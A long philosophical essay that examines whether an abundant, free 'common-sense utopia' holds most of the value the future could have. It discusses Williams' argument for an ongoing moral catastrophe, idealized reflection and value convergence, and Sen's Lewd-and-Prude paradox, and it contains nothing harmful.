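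Autonomy seems a good candidate for a threshold. A person who can choose her work, her companions and her beliefs has most of what people want from freedom, and another thousand possible careers would add little. Thresholds are harder to set for friendship and understanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that minds unlike ours might reach vastly greater depths of love, mutual connection and artistic achievement. If a score of 1 is the deepest friendship any feasible mind could have, the best human friendships might score 0.01, well below even the lower threshold of 0.2.

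An easygoing pluralist can accept that such friendships are possible. She can hold that people who love and understand one another already have most of what makes friendship valuable, and refuse to risk their world for a small chance of something far deeper. Whether she is right depends on what makes friendship valuable, and counting it as one good among several doesn't settle that.

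## Does the record of past moral error suggest that we are missing serious wrongs?

The view that common-sense utopia has most of what matters relies on present-day moral judgement, and moral judgement has failed badly before. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that since farming began, most people have lived in societies with some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments and rigid social ranks. They attribute these arrangements to prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, and say that often even the victims couldn't easily see that the arrangements were wrong. People in a future utopia might be content and still miss wrongs just as serious.

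In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Evan Williams (2015) argues that our own society is probably missing serious wrongs. He calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious (closer to death or slavery than to an insult), happens on a large scale, and is the shared responsibility of many members of society. One of his arguments draws on history, and the other on the large number of ways a society can go wrong.

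### The argument from history

John Danaher's blog post *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) reduces the historical argument to two premises and a conclusion:

- The members of most past societies were unknowingly complicit in moral catastrophes.
- We have reason to think that the present resembles the past.
- So we are probably complicit in a moral catastrophe too.

Williams supports the first premise by pointing to the crusaders, inquisitors and slave-owners who spoke of justice and honour. He finds it hard to believe they were all pretending. He also doubts that anyone could name more than a few earlier societies that avoided systematic discrimination, needless wars and routine torture, though he admits he isn't a historian and is largely giving his own impression.

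To support the second premise, Williams compares us with the Romans, who congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while still crucifying people and keeping slaves. His parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. If today's values are the right ones, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He thinks it naive to assume that we live at such a privileged moment, since the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right.

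Williams is addressing moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. A commenter on a blog post also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* rejects this assumption, saying that people in a hundred years may condemn us but "there's no one true reference frame". But a relativist can still be wrong by their own standards. A Roman who would have condemned slavery after learning more and reasoning better was mistaken by a standard he would have accepted.

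A realist might object that we identify past errors by present standards. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, concedes that it is trivial that values have moved towards modern ones, since modern values shaped our own. In *Reply to Comments* (2019), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who wrote a book on the evolution of moral progress, respond to critics with a similar complaint, that nobody can study moral progress without presupposing a moral theory.

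But doubts about our present standards hardly help to defend our present conduct. If our standards are roughly right, earlier societies confidently made terrible mistakes, as Williams says. If our standards are badly wrong, we are probably making terrible mistakes ourselves. Doubt would reassure us only if our standards were too strict, so that neither the Romans nor we have done much wrong, and few people would want to say that about slavery.

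The choice of standard affects how much progress we see. Forethought suggests that if American women had kept having at least four children each on average, the country would now have over a billion people. To a total utilitarian, the move to smaller families may therefore be an enormous loss of wellbeing, while many others would count it as a gain in women's freedom.

### People who objected at the time

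Many people in past societies knew that some practices of their time were wrong. Enslaved people, for example, ran away and rebelled. Taliaferro (2015), answering a reader's question on a philosophy website, notes that substantial numbers of white people in the eighteenth century did not believe that black people were subhuman. He adds that slavery seemed as basic as any natural phenomenon in ancient Greece and Rome, so dissent was more common in some societies than in others.

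If past wrongs usually had critics, present wrongs probably do too, and we can look for those wrongs among the complaints people already make. The comparison with common-sense utopia is then less worrying, because a wrong like slavery could hardly continue among free and happy people without anyone noticing.

However, that reassurance applies only to those who can complain. Forethought argues that much past progress happened because mistreated groups persuaded, protested and went on strike. The roughly 200 million chickens people slaughter every day can't do any of these things. Future engineers might also design digital minds that never object to servitude, and people who never come to exist can't complain about it.

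The historical record is a poor guide to how common such silent wrongs are. It consists mostly of errors that somebody exposed, so it would contain few silent ones whether they were rare or common. The three examples also differ in what is disputed. A chicken exists and may be suffering, so the dispute is about how much its suffering matters, whereas for people who never exist, philosophers disagree about whether there is anyone to wrong.

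### Whether moral knowledge has improved

Philosophers of science have long discussed a similar argument, the pessimistic meta-induction. *Understanding scientific progress* explains that, according to this argument, most past scientific theories turned out to be false, so we have reason to expect that most current ones will too, however well the direct evidence supports them. The article adds that there are reasons to think this general version greatly overstates how far history undermines current theories.

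Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, describe the ethical version. If there has been moral progress, people used to be deeply wrong about morality, and we may be unable to rule out that we still are. Stokes (2017), in *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress*, looks for an account of progress that lets us revise our moral beliefs without becoming less committed to them in the meantime. For example, doubting that we know the whole truth about cruelty shouldn't make anyone feel freer to be cruel.

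A false scientific theory can still be very accurate, as Newton's mechanics is when engineers use it to build bridges. Similarly, each generation's moral outlook could contain errors and still be much better than the one before. In *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell call it extremely implausible, given our predecessors' errors, that human beings can now discern all the moral facts. That seems right, but we could be missing some moral facts and still be far less wrong than the Romans were.

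How much our moral judgement has improved depends partly on why moral views changed. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that people have moved closer to moral truths. According to Sauer and colleagues, he thinks nothing else explains why attitudes to torture, slavery and conquest changed so recently and in such a consistent direction. He suggests that less biased people tend to be more influential, because cognitive ability both reduces bias and brings prestige.

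Nathan Cofnas and Jeroen Hopster offer debunking explanations, which account for the change without assuming that the new beliefs are true. According to Sauer and colleagues, Cofnas and Hopster argue that liberal values spread because people like the protection they provide, and because liberal societies are better at cooperating and become richer. Huemer points out that debunking explanations couldn't show that there are no moral facts. But if these explanations are correct, the spread of liberal values gives us little reason to think we are getting closer to those facts. We might also expect the remaining errors to be in our treatment of beings who can offer nothing in return.

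We also can't assume that more education has made us better judges. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine the evidence that moral progress often comes from people reasoning their way to better moral views, as many writers believe. They conclude that the evidence supports none of the empirical assumptions behind this claim. Reasoning may still have played a large part in moral progress, but at present we don't know.

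### Twenty chances to be wrong

Williams's other argument does not rely on history. He asks readers to imagine that all their favourite political causes have triumphed and society is exactly as they would like it. He thinks a moral catastrophe would probably still be taking place, because a society could go wrong on so many questions, including who has moral standing, what harms people, how binding promises are, how to respond to injustice and what we owe to future generations.

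On many of these questions, people can go wrong in opposite directions. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, Williams says, the United States has allowed about a million killings a year for decades. If moral importance depends on degree of consciousness, and pigs have even a hundredth of ours, killing a hundred million pigs a year is comparably bad. If neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, he worries about the million or so women each year who become pregnant by accident and raise the child, because their culture may have taught them to accept a life-changing burden for no good reason.

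He supposes that we are 95% confident of avoiding catastrophe on each of 15 independent issues. The chance of avoiding it on all 15 is then 0.95^15, or about 46%. With 20 issues, it falls to 0.95^20, or about 36%.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. The table keeps the chance of each of 20 errors at 5% and changes only how the errors are related.

| Relation between the 20 possible errors | Chance of no error |
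|---|---|
| Each one rules out all the others | 0% |
| They form ten pairs of opposites, and only one of each pair can occur | 35% |
| They are independent | 36% |
| They depend on whether the society judges well in general | 74% |
| They all occur together or not at all | 95% |

Williams points out that some errors exclude each other, since nobody can punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. Pairing such errors raises the probability that we are making at least one, but only by about one percentage point.

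A shared cause makes much more difference. In the fourth row, a society has a 90% chance of judging well, with a 1% chance of error on each issue, and a 10% chance of judging badly, with a 41% chance of error on each. The average chance of error is still 5%, but the society now has about a 74% chance of avoiding every error. If it judges badly, it can expect to make about eight errors at once.

History suggests that such shared causes are common. Sevilla's *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead's writing on Bayesian Ethics* describes Beckstead's view that past moral errors were widespread, correlated and biased, even where people felt very confident. One belief about which people matter morally can support slavery, conquest and segregation. Correlation therefore makes it more likely that we have escaped catastrophe altogether, but it also means that one bad assumption could affect much of how we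 live.

The 5% is only illustrative. Williams considers his figures very conservative, because he thinks a full list would have far more than 15 items and some errors would be much more likely than 5%. But if we were 99% confident on each of 20 independent issues, the chance of no error would be 82%. The number of issues also depends on how finely we divide them. Listing pigs, chickens and fish separately turns one issue into three, but someone who is wrong about pigs is probably wrong about chickens too.

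Williams wants society to respond by speeding up intellectual progress and making itself flexible enough to correct mistakes quickly. Danaher objects that if we are as uncertain as the argument suggests, these remedies could also lead to catastrophe, as moral revolutions sometimes have. If some of our moral knowledge is secure, he argues, we should judge reforms by that knowledge. His candidate for such knowledge is the principle that it is better to minimise suffering than to maximise joy. Common-sense utopia does very well by that standard.

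### Six outlooks on the present

Moorhouse and MacAskill use the present world to answer the charge of idiosyncrasy. They list six moral outlooks and describe what adherents of each could regard as an ongoing catastrophe. The last column of the table below addresses whether the same complaint would apply to common-sense utopia.

| Outlook | What its supporters find catastrophic today | In common-sense utopia |
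|---|---|---|
| Most religious views | Most people follow the wrong faith or none, and spiritual values are eroding | Could continue |
| Conservative morality | Sex before marriage, falling marriage and birth rates, gambling and drug use | Could continue |
| Pro-life ethics | More than 70 million abortions a year, over 100 times the number of homicides | Could continue |
| Cosmopolitan ethics | Millions of children die of easily preventable diseases, and migration laws restrict freedom and make the world poorer | Mostly gone |
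| Environmentalism | Climate change, damaged ecosystems and the loss of species | Mostly gone |
| Communism and some forms of socialism | Capitalism, extreme inequality and alienated workers | Unclear |

The table is good evidence that people can think the world is deeply flawed without being totalists or hedonists, but weaker evidence that they share a demanding standard. Several of these outlooks belong to movements, and people usually form a movement because they want to change something, so we could probably compile a similar list in a much better world. Some of the complaints also conflict, since many liberals welcome the sexual freedom that conservatives deplore.

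Moorhouse and MacAskill introduce the table by saying it isn't idiosyncratic to think that modern society has squandered "most possible values". Below the table, they claim only that, on these views, society has lost "a significant fraction" of its potential value. The second claim is weaker, because a fifth is a significant fraction but far from most.

If value is defined by gambles, an environmentalist who thinks the world has less than half the value it could have would have to prefer a coin toss between the best achievable world and extinction to keeping the world as it is. Some people who regard abortion as murder might accept such a gamble, but it is hard to believe that most people with these six outlooks would.

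Moorhouse and MacAskill also acknowledge that abundance and progress might resolve today's flaws on their own, so someone can think the world is terrible and still think a great future is easy to reach. The religious, conservative and pro-life complaints matter most here, because freedom and wealth wouldn't remove them and might make some worse. People with ordinary views therefore have a reason to find common-sense utopia seriously deficient.

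But they don't support the tiny fractions that come from linear views. A conservative might be delighted with a version of common-sense utopia in which people married young and stayed faithful, even if nobody ever left the solar system.

### From a grave wrong to most of the value

A wrong can meet Williams's standard for a catastrophe and still remove only a small part of a large civilisation's value. He has in mind wrongs that seriously victimise about a million people a year, or that are comparable in scale and severity. He compares this scale to the number of Jews murdered each year in the Holocaust. Suppose that the hundred billion people of common-sense utopia live for a century each, so there are about a billion births a year. If a million of those born each year had lives with no value, and everyone else flourished, the wrong would be monstrous, but a totalist would say that the civilisation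 had lost only a thousandth of its value.

Some of the wrongs Williams considers may have even less to do with how good the world is. More than 800,000 American couples divorce each year after solemnly promising to stay together until death. Williams suggests that this could be a moral catastrophe if keeping promises is about as important as not harming people. But a world where many people break their vows could also have many happy second marriages.

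Factory farming is different because it has so many victims. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals each year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. If they are right, a single practice can cancel most of the value of a world that many people enjoy. Common-sense utopia excludes factory farming by definition, but it could contain another wrong on the same scale, perhaps towards digital beings whose interests nobody recognises.

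Wealth alone might not prevent serious wrongs. Forethought points out that factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and that people now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms. Greater wealth seems to have made this wrong larger by allowing more people to buy meat. But Williams argues that rich societies can correct their mistakes more easily. A country that decided to stop eating animals would have to retrain workers and change what farmers grow, which a poor country might be unable to afford.

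The abolition of slavery doesn't settle whether wealth or moral insight matters more. Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, argues that changes in belief were closely tied to changes in institutions and social practices. A wealthy society may still need some reason to ask whom it is mistreating.

Even if every grave error removed more than half of a future's value, Williams's argument would not make great futures as rare as Moorhouse and MacAskill believe. With a 5% chance of such an error on each independent issue, it would take 90 issues to bring the chance of avoiding every such error below 1%, the cut-off for a fussy view. With 20 issues, the chance of error on each would have to be more than 20%.

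The comparison is rough, because Williams's percentages reflect uncertainty about which moral claims are true, while someone who holds a fussy view treats its claims as settled. Abundance might also remove some issues and create others. If only eight of the original twenty issues remained, the chance of getting them all right would be about 66%.

On a linear view, a future can also fall far short because it is small, even if no one does anything wrong. The history of moral error offers little support for this worry, since it is hard to think of a past society that later generations condemn for having had too few people.

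## Would further reflection lead people to judge ordinary flourishing deficient?

The history of moral error matters here partly because people who learn more sometimes change their minds. MacAskill relies on this when he proposes using the conclusions people would reach after ideal reflection in place of a "correct" ethics. By that standard, surveys of current opinion are much weaker evidence, since most people have never thought for long about how good the future could be. The charge of idiosyncrasy would largely fail if nearly everyone, given full information, sound reasoning and ample time, came to think that common-sense utopia has only a small fraction of the achievable value. Anyone who makes this reply has to show both that reflection would lead to that conclusion and that people should trust it over their current views.

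### Why a better-informed self should have a say

According to ideal-adviser theories, a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of that person would want for them. Henry Sidgwick discussed an early form of this idea, and some philosophers extend it from a person's own good to everything that person has reason to value. These theories handle simple mistakes well. If someone reaches for a glass of petrol thinking it is gin, her better-informed self would tell her not to drink it.

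A similar mistake could explain why people prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a one-in-ten chance of the best feasible future. They have never experienced that best future, and they may undervalue it if it contains deeper love or understanding than any human has reached. But more information might not change their preference. For example, they may already believe that 20 billion galaxies are reachable and not care about filling them.

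In *Why idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch challenges people who think that our attitudes determine what is valuable to explain why they appeal to idealized attitudes rather than actual ones. Preferring ideal conditions makes sense for a watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a charged battery is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right, and we would lose that reason for changing the battery.

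A moral realist can value careful reflection because it helps us find truths about value that don't depend on our attitudes. Someone who thinks that value does depend on our attitudes can't give that reason, since on their view there are no such truths to find. David Sobel defended such views against this challenge, and Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

One possible defence compares value with colour. Even if being red is only a matter of how things look to people, we still judge a tomato's colour by how it looks in daylight, not under a green lamp. But we can settle on daylight partly because people mostly agree about how tomatoes look in it. If people who reflected under good conditions disagreed about common-sense utopia, we couldn't use the comparison to decide whose verdict to accept.

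A more modest reason to idealize people's preferences doesn't require an independent moral truth. People want to choose between futures as they really would be, just as the woman who mistook petrol for gin wanted gin. This justifies correcting factual errors, but it doesn't obviously justify changing what someone cares about for its own sake. A person who comes to care about distant galaxies full of strangers may have changed in that way.

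### Which version of a person counts

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how strange a fully informed version of himself might be. No human brain could hold that much information, so he imagines this self with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its favourite world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. As far as it can explain, this world isn't conscious, and it can't make him see the appeal. Carlsmith could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but this other self insists it would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious that he is missing or has turned into an alien.

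The puppies are in much the same position as common-sense utopia. We can see what is good about them, and a far more capable version of us might dismiss them. We would need some reason to defer to that version, since brainwashing or a blow to the head could also produce a version of us with new values. Carlsmith considers three ways to say which changes count as idealization, and finds problems with each:

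- We could choose one procedure for everyone, such as giving people full information. But information alone doesn't settle a conflict between two things a person cares about, and the order in which people learn things could affect where they end up.
- We could use whatever procedure a person now favours. But people may be torn about how to reflect, and their present opinion on that question would become the one opinion that reflection couldn't correct.
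- We could use whatever procedure a person's idealized self would favour. But we need a procedure to identify that self in the first place, and a victim of brainwashing may heartily approve of the brainwashing.

Carlsmith thinks he can still call some choices mistakes, even if idealized versions of him disagree about much else. Hardly any plausible version would devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, for example. Most idealized versions of most people would probably also prefer common-sense utopia to extinction. But the narrow-target view depends on how far common-sense utopia falls short of the best future, and the versions could easily disagree about that.

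He thinks people ultimately have to decide for themselves how much to listen to their hypothetical selves. Someone who prefers the guaranteed utopia could learn that many of her wiser selves would call it a tragic waste, take that seriously, and still choose it.

Many people might ignore what they would conclude after further reflection. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, the buyer might no longer see why a partner's interests should count for more than a stranger's, but few people would change the present for that reason. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of such reflection senseless, expect it not to change their views, or regard their reflective self as an unwelcome stranger. Others would accept only reflection that took some conviction for granted, such as their faith. The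 reflective self could not always persuade them, just as we could not easily explain online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

These are guesses about psychology, and a person can be wrong to refuse good advice. For a realist, her refusal doesn't affect what is true. But if the advice is supposed to get its authority from her own attitudes, her unwillingness to defer is one of those attitudes.

### Whether reflection raises people's standards

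Setting aside these doubts about authority, we still have to predict what people would conclude. Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to think that much more reflection would make people more easygoing. Their comparison with the hedonic treadmill suggests that people who got used to common-sense utopia would raise their standards, and the same could happen in each better world they reached.

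Repeatedly discovering that better futures are feasible could greatly lower people's rating of their own. Suppose people reach a future they had placed near the top of the scale, then realise that the best feasible future is twice as good as they had thought. Their future is then worth about half of the best. After two more such discoveries, it would be worth only about an eighth.

However, people can raise their expectations without discovering anything. For example, they get bored with music that is as good as it ever was. People in rich countries have many complaints, but few would accept a coin toss that would either fix every complaint or cause human extinction, so their complaints don't show that they consider the present less than half as good as the best future.

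Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that people might engineer themselves and their children to be delighted with mediocre circumstances. Living in utopia would not make anyone mind the empty galaxies, so if people came to mind them on reflection, it would have to be because of an argument.

The argument would presumably be that easygoing views are hard to state consistently. An easygoing person might start out thinking that more flourishing adds little beyond some point, then give up that view after considering the objections to each kind of bounded view. Forethought thinks it plausible that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI would make people much more likely to adopt linear views.

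Defenders of narrow-target views are a small example of people changing their judgement on reflection, since their intuitions favour the guaranteed utopia but they have come to distrust those intuitions. However, people who write about the value of distant galaxies may be unusually willing to accept arguments that conflict with their intuitions.

Reflection can also lead away from linear views. A totalist who realises she would have to prefer a 0.001% chance of the best feasible future to a guaranteed common-sense utopia might decide that totalism must be wrong. Each kind of view has implications that could make a thoughtful person abandon it, so counting the difficulties for only one kind doesn't tell us which view she would hold after reflection.

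Her conclusion depends largely on how she reflects. Philosophers often recommend reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our general principles and our judgements about particular cases until they fit together. But someone who puts simplicity first may keep the principle that twice as much flourishing is twice as good and give up her judgement about the gamble, while someone who trusts that judgement more will keep it and accept a messier principle. Carlsmith points out that we can even come to distrust a way of reflecting because it would make us give up something we cherish. An easygoing person could object in this way to any procedure that led her to dismiss common-sense utopia.

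If she said it about every result she disliked, reflection could never correct her. But a defender of the linear view who dismisses every contrary intuition as bias is equally hard to correct.

She might also decline to adopt any complete formula. Her opinions would then be hard to state consistently, which many philosophers would count as a failure of reflection. Carlsmith asks why consistency should override everything else a person cares about, though he thinks more can be said for giving it special status.

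### Why reflection might not bring agreement

If people can reflect carefully and still weigh these things differently, they may end up with different standards. Forethought argues that this is likely. It compares people reflecting to walkers who start from the same spot. Whichever way they go, they must still be close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles. On this view, people agree today partly because they have reflected so little. Future people could reflect much more, since each might run billions of simulations in which they think for millions of years, and some might also redesign their own minds.

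The comparison to walkers is misleading if something leads people who reflect to the same conclusions. Mathematicians who start from different hunches often end up accepting the same proof. Some moral disagreements are about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Those disagreements should shrink as people learn more. Thoughtful people might also treat one another's considered opinions as evidence and come to agree more.

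Values have already converged to some extent. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which finds that as societies industrialise, people tend to move away from traditional values and later emphasise self-expression more. But reflection may have had little to do with this. Trade and the threat of conflict may instead have rewarded conformity. For instance, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

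If moral realism is true, reflection is more likely to lead people to the same beliefs, but Forethought expects the correct view to strike most people as weird or even alien. If internalists are right that moral beliefs motivate us by their nature, people may avoid learning truths that would turn them against their own interests, much as some of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think a person can hold a moral belief and feel no pull to act on it, so on their view people could conclude that common-sense utopia is a terrible waste and happily go on living there.

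If the moral truth is alien to us, common-sense utopia probably falls short of it, because its description lists things that already appeal to us. That wouldn't show that totalism is true, though, since the moral truth might instead be that people should leave nearly every galaxy empty.

Antirealists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. Forethought focuses on subjectivism, which holds that one future is better than another, relative to a person, if that person prefers it or would prefer it after suitable reflection. On this view, people are more likely to care about what is best by their own standards, but they have less reason to agree about what is best. A subjectivist could hope that there is one objectively correct way to reflect. Forethought replies that this hope is in tension with the suspicion of objective correctness that makes subjectivism attractive.

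If each person reflects in their own way, they will have to settle many questions that facts and logic leave open, which Forethought calls "free parameters". For example, two people who both become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. The candidates include experiences that no human has had, and some that a person couldn't have without becoming someone else. If no fact settles which of these are best, Forethought thinks that shared human preferences are far too weak to lead both people to the same answer among an astronomical number of possibilities.

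People who aren't utilitarians have even more questions to settle, such as which goods matter apart from welfare, how to trade them off and how quickly their value levels off. They can also differ in how they reflect, including how much weight they give intuitions and how far they are willing to move from their original values.

People with very different values might come to agree about what is good by having the same blissful experiences. On one view that Forethought discusses, goodness is a property of experiences that we are directly aware of, so having a good experience makes us more likely to believe that it is good. Forethought sees some merit in this view but advises against confidence in it. Even if it is right, the best experiences may be possible only for minds very unlike ours, and people can't learn in this way from experiences they can't have.

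Forethought therefore doubts the common middle position that humans would agree after reflection but aliens and AIs would not. If human nature is too weak to make humans agree, something else would have to, such as a decisive argument or the felt goodness of an experience. That would probably also lead many non-human minds to agree.

### Narrow ideals without a common standard

Forethought assumes that the target is narrow, so using the expected disagreement as evidence of narrowness would be circular. How much a disagreement matters depends on how fussy people already are. Take two easygoing people who both believe in a low ceiling on humanity's contribution, one using the curve 1 − e^(−x/3) and the other x/(x + 3). If humanity could achieve at most ten units of flourishing, a future with five is worth 84% of the best to one of them and 81% to the other. They would be content with the same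 future despite disagreeing about the formula. By contrast, two totalists who disagree about which experience is best might each consider the other's ideal future nearly worthless.

Among fussy people, open parameters make each person's ideal narrow, but they also leave people with no shared standard for judging ordinary futures deficient. Suppose a hundred people have finished reflecting, and each assigns a value of 1 to their own ideal future, 0.01 to each other person's ideal and 0.1 to common-sense utopia. They all agree that common-sense utopia loses nine tenths of the achievable value, but each would give a different account of what is missing.

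If we chose one of the hundred ideals at random, its expected value to each person would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, so all hundred would prefer common-sense utopia. The numbers are invented, and the preference would reverse with only five people, because the random ideal would then be worth about 0.21 to each of them. They might do even better by bargaining. But people could all judge common-sense utopia deficient without agreeing on what would be better.

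If reflection led people to judge ordinary flourishing deficient, having a demanding standard would be normal, and in that sense not idiosyncratic. But this wouldn't show that many people share the particular standard behind the tiniest fractions, on which value is linear in resources. And if subjectivism is true, the people of common-sense utopia are mistaken only if they themselves would reject their world after reflection, whatever a philosopher from another century would conclude.

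MacAskill, a leading defender of the narrow-target view, allows that reflection might bring him closer to the ordinary judgement about common-sense utopia. According to Forethought, he thinks he is much more likely to have strong preferences about the whole cosmos after reflection if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge, and much more likely to have preferences close to today's common sense if there would be almost no convergence.

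He has also changed his estimate of how well the future will go. In *What We Owe the Future*, he estimated its expected value, given survival, at under 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that some of the arguments about convergence and compromise then moved his estimate closer to 10%, and that further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

These percentages are averages over all the futures that might follow survival. An estimate of 10% could mean that every such future has a tenth of the best one's value, or that one in ten is as good as the best and the rest are worth almost nothing. So we can't infer from them what MacAskill thinks common-sense utopia is worth. The arguments that raised his estimate were about whether people would find a narrow target, by agreeing or compromising, and he still thinks the target is narrow. But the estimate rose at least fivefold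 after he had written a book on the subject, so further reflection could well change it again.

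## Could one future satisfy nearly everyone's preferences?

Even if people never agree about what is best, a future might still give each of them what they want. Judging a future by whether it does this seems to need less theory than any other standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill call one such view easygoing liberalism. Its supporters want people to live the lives they choose and don't much mind what they choose, so they think wealth and freedom are basically enough for a mostly-great future. Common-sense utopia does extremely well by that standard.

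Moorhouse and MacAskill have doubts even about a future where everyone gets most of what they "self-interestedly want". People also have other-regarding preferences, which are about how other people live or how the world is. A woman might want a warm house and a long life for herself, and also want her grandchildren to keep their faith and nobody to eat meat. Her house doesn't stop her neighbour from having one, but her wish about meat conflicts with the wishes of people who like eating it.

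### What abundance can supply

Most wishes about one's own life are easy to satisfy with enough money, because a second house adds less than the first. Forethought thinks that decision-makers in a very advanced society could be millions or even billions of times richer than we are. They would soon have most of what they wanted for themselves, and would then spend more on whatever they still wanted more of. This often includes altruistic goals, since helping twice as many people can seem twice as good.

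Some selfish wishes also have no natural limit. Forethought's examples include wanting 2,000 identical blissful copies of oneself twice as much as 1,000, and wanting to own galaxies as collector's items. Other selfish wishes are competitive, such as wanting more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. If two rivals each want more than the other, abundance can't satisfy both.

Forethought also doubts that wealth makes people generous. It estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income. This is weak evidence that their preferences are selfish, because many billionaires hold their wealth as shares in companies they want to control, or may plan to give it away later.

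### Free choices that nobody prefers

The economist Amartya Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* that preferences about other people can bring two principles into conflict, even when there are only two people and one book. The first principle is that some matters are a person's own business. Society should let you sleep on your back or your belly, for example, even if most of your neighbours think you must sleep on your back. The second is the Pareto principle. As *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) explains it, if everyone prefers one state of affairs to another, social welfare must be higher in the first.

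In Sen's best-known example, two men called Lewd and Prude have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would get even more enjoyment from making Prude read it. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
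|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Three judgements then seem reasonable:

- If Prude isn't going to read the book, whether Lewd reads it is Lewd's own business. He wants to, so Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
- If Lewd isn't going to read it, whether Prude reads it is Prude's own business. He doesn't want to, so nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it.
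- Both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it.

Econlib points out that the judgements form a cycle. Whichever outcome we choose, one of them implies that another would be better.

If each man does as he likes, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, though both would have preferred the reverse. The people of common-sense utopia are free to do almost anything harmless, so they too could end up with a world they all rank below another they could have had.

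Prude's first preference is that nobody read the book, although a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) says Lewd and Prude's "joint first preference" is for Prude to read it. The passage also reports Sen's complaint that the Pareto principle therefore leads to an illiberal result, but the principle alone only rules out Lewd reading the book. Prude ends up with it only if we also respect Lewd's right to choose reading it over leaving it unread.

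Sen's proof uses only rankings, so it doesn't show how much anyone loses. Lewd and Prude might both have wonderful lives and care no more about the book than about what's for dinner. The loss would be large only for people who care more about how others live than about almost anything in their own lives.

The two men could also make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd promises not to. A liberal might accept this, since both would give up their rights freely. But deals don't remove every conflict. According to Zamora Bonilla, Chung proved in 2019 that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even under more sophisticated assumptions than Sen's.

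### Leaving some preferences out

The paradox disappears if Lewd cares only about what Lewd reads and Prude only about what Prude reads. Lewd then reads the book, Prude doesn't, and both get what they want. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, Christian List describes restricting the preferences people may have as one of the standard ways to escape the paradox. Although a society can't choose its members' preferences, a theorist can refuse to count some of them.

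The economist John Harsanyi excludes some preferences in a chapter of Amartya Sen and Bernard Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He thinks that only a person's own preferences can ultimately determine what is good for that person. He corrects those preferences for false beliefs, careless reasoning and passing emotion, then excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice even if they survive the correction. He argues that our duties to others rest on goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person could oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it.

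Such preferences also exist outside thought experiments. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes research that uses money-burning and vendetta games to study people's willingness to make others worse off, even at a cost to themselves.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude more. He distinguished personal preferences, about what one has or does oneself, from external preferences, about what other people have or do. He worried that counting external preferences lets some people count more than once. Suppose Clara and David want the same plot of land equally strongly, and eight neighbours with no use for it want Clara to have it because they like her family. Clara wins by nine to one if we count every preference, but she and David tie if we count only personal ones.

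Yew-Kwang Ng, another economist, argues that social evaluation should ignore concern for other people's welfare, whether kind or malicious. If we applied this to futures and counted only people's wishes about their own lives, a total utilitarian's wish for 20 billion joyful galaxies would not count. Common-sense utopia would then be close to the best future for almost everyone living in it.

However, these exclusions need a moral standard. Sen and Williams point out that anyone who values personal preferences above external ones has rejected welfarism, the view that we should judge states of affairs only by people's welfare or by how far they get what they want. Two equally strong wishes would count differently because of what they are about. Harsanyi acknowledges part of the problem in a note, where he says that an earlier philosopher, Leonard Nelson, distinguished legitimate interests from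 illegitimate ones without giving a clear criterion. Harsanyi leaves the search for one to another occasion.

Even correcting preferences for poor reasoning is controversial. Heath (1988) argues in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice* that screening out rash decisions makes Harsanyi's theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to liberty.

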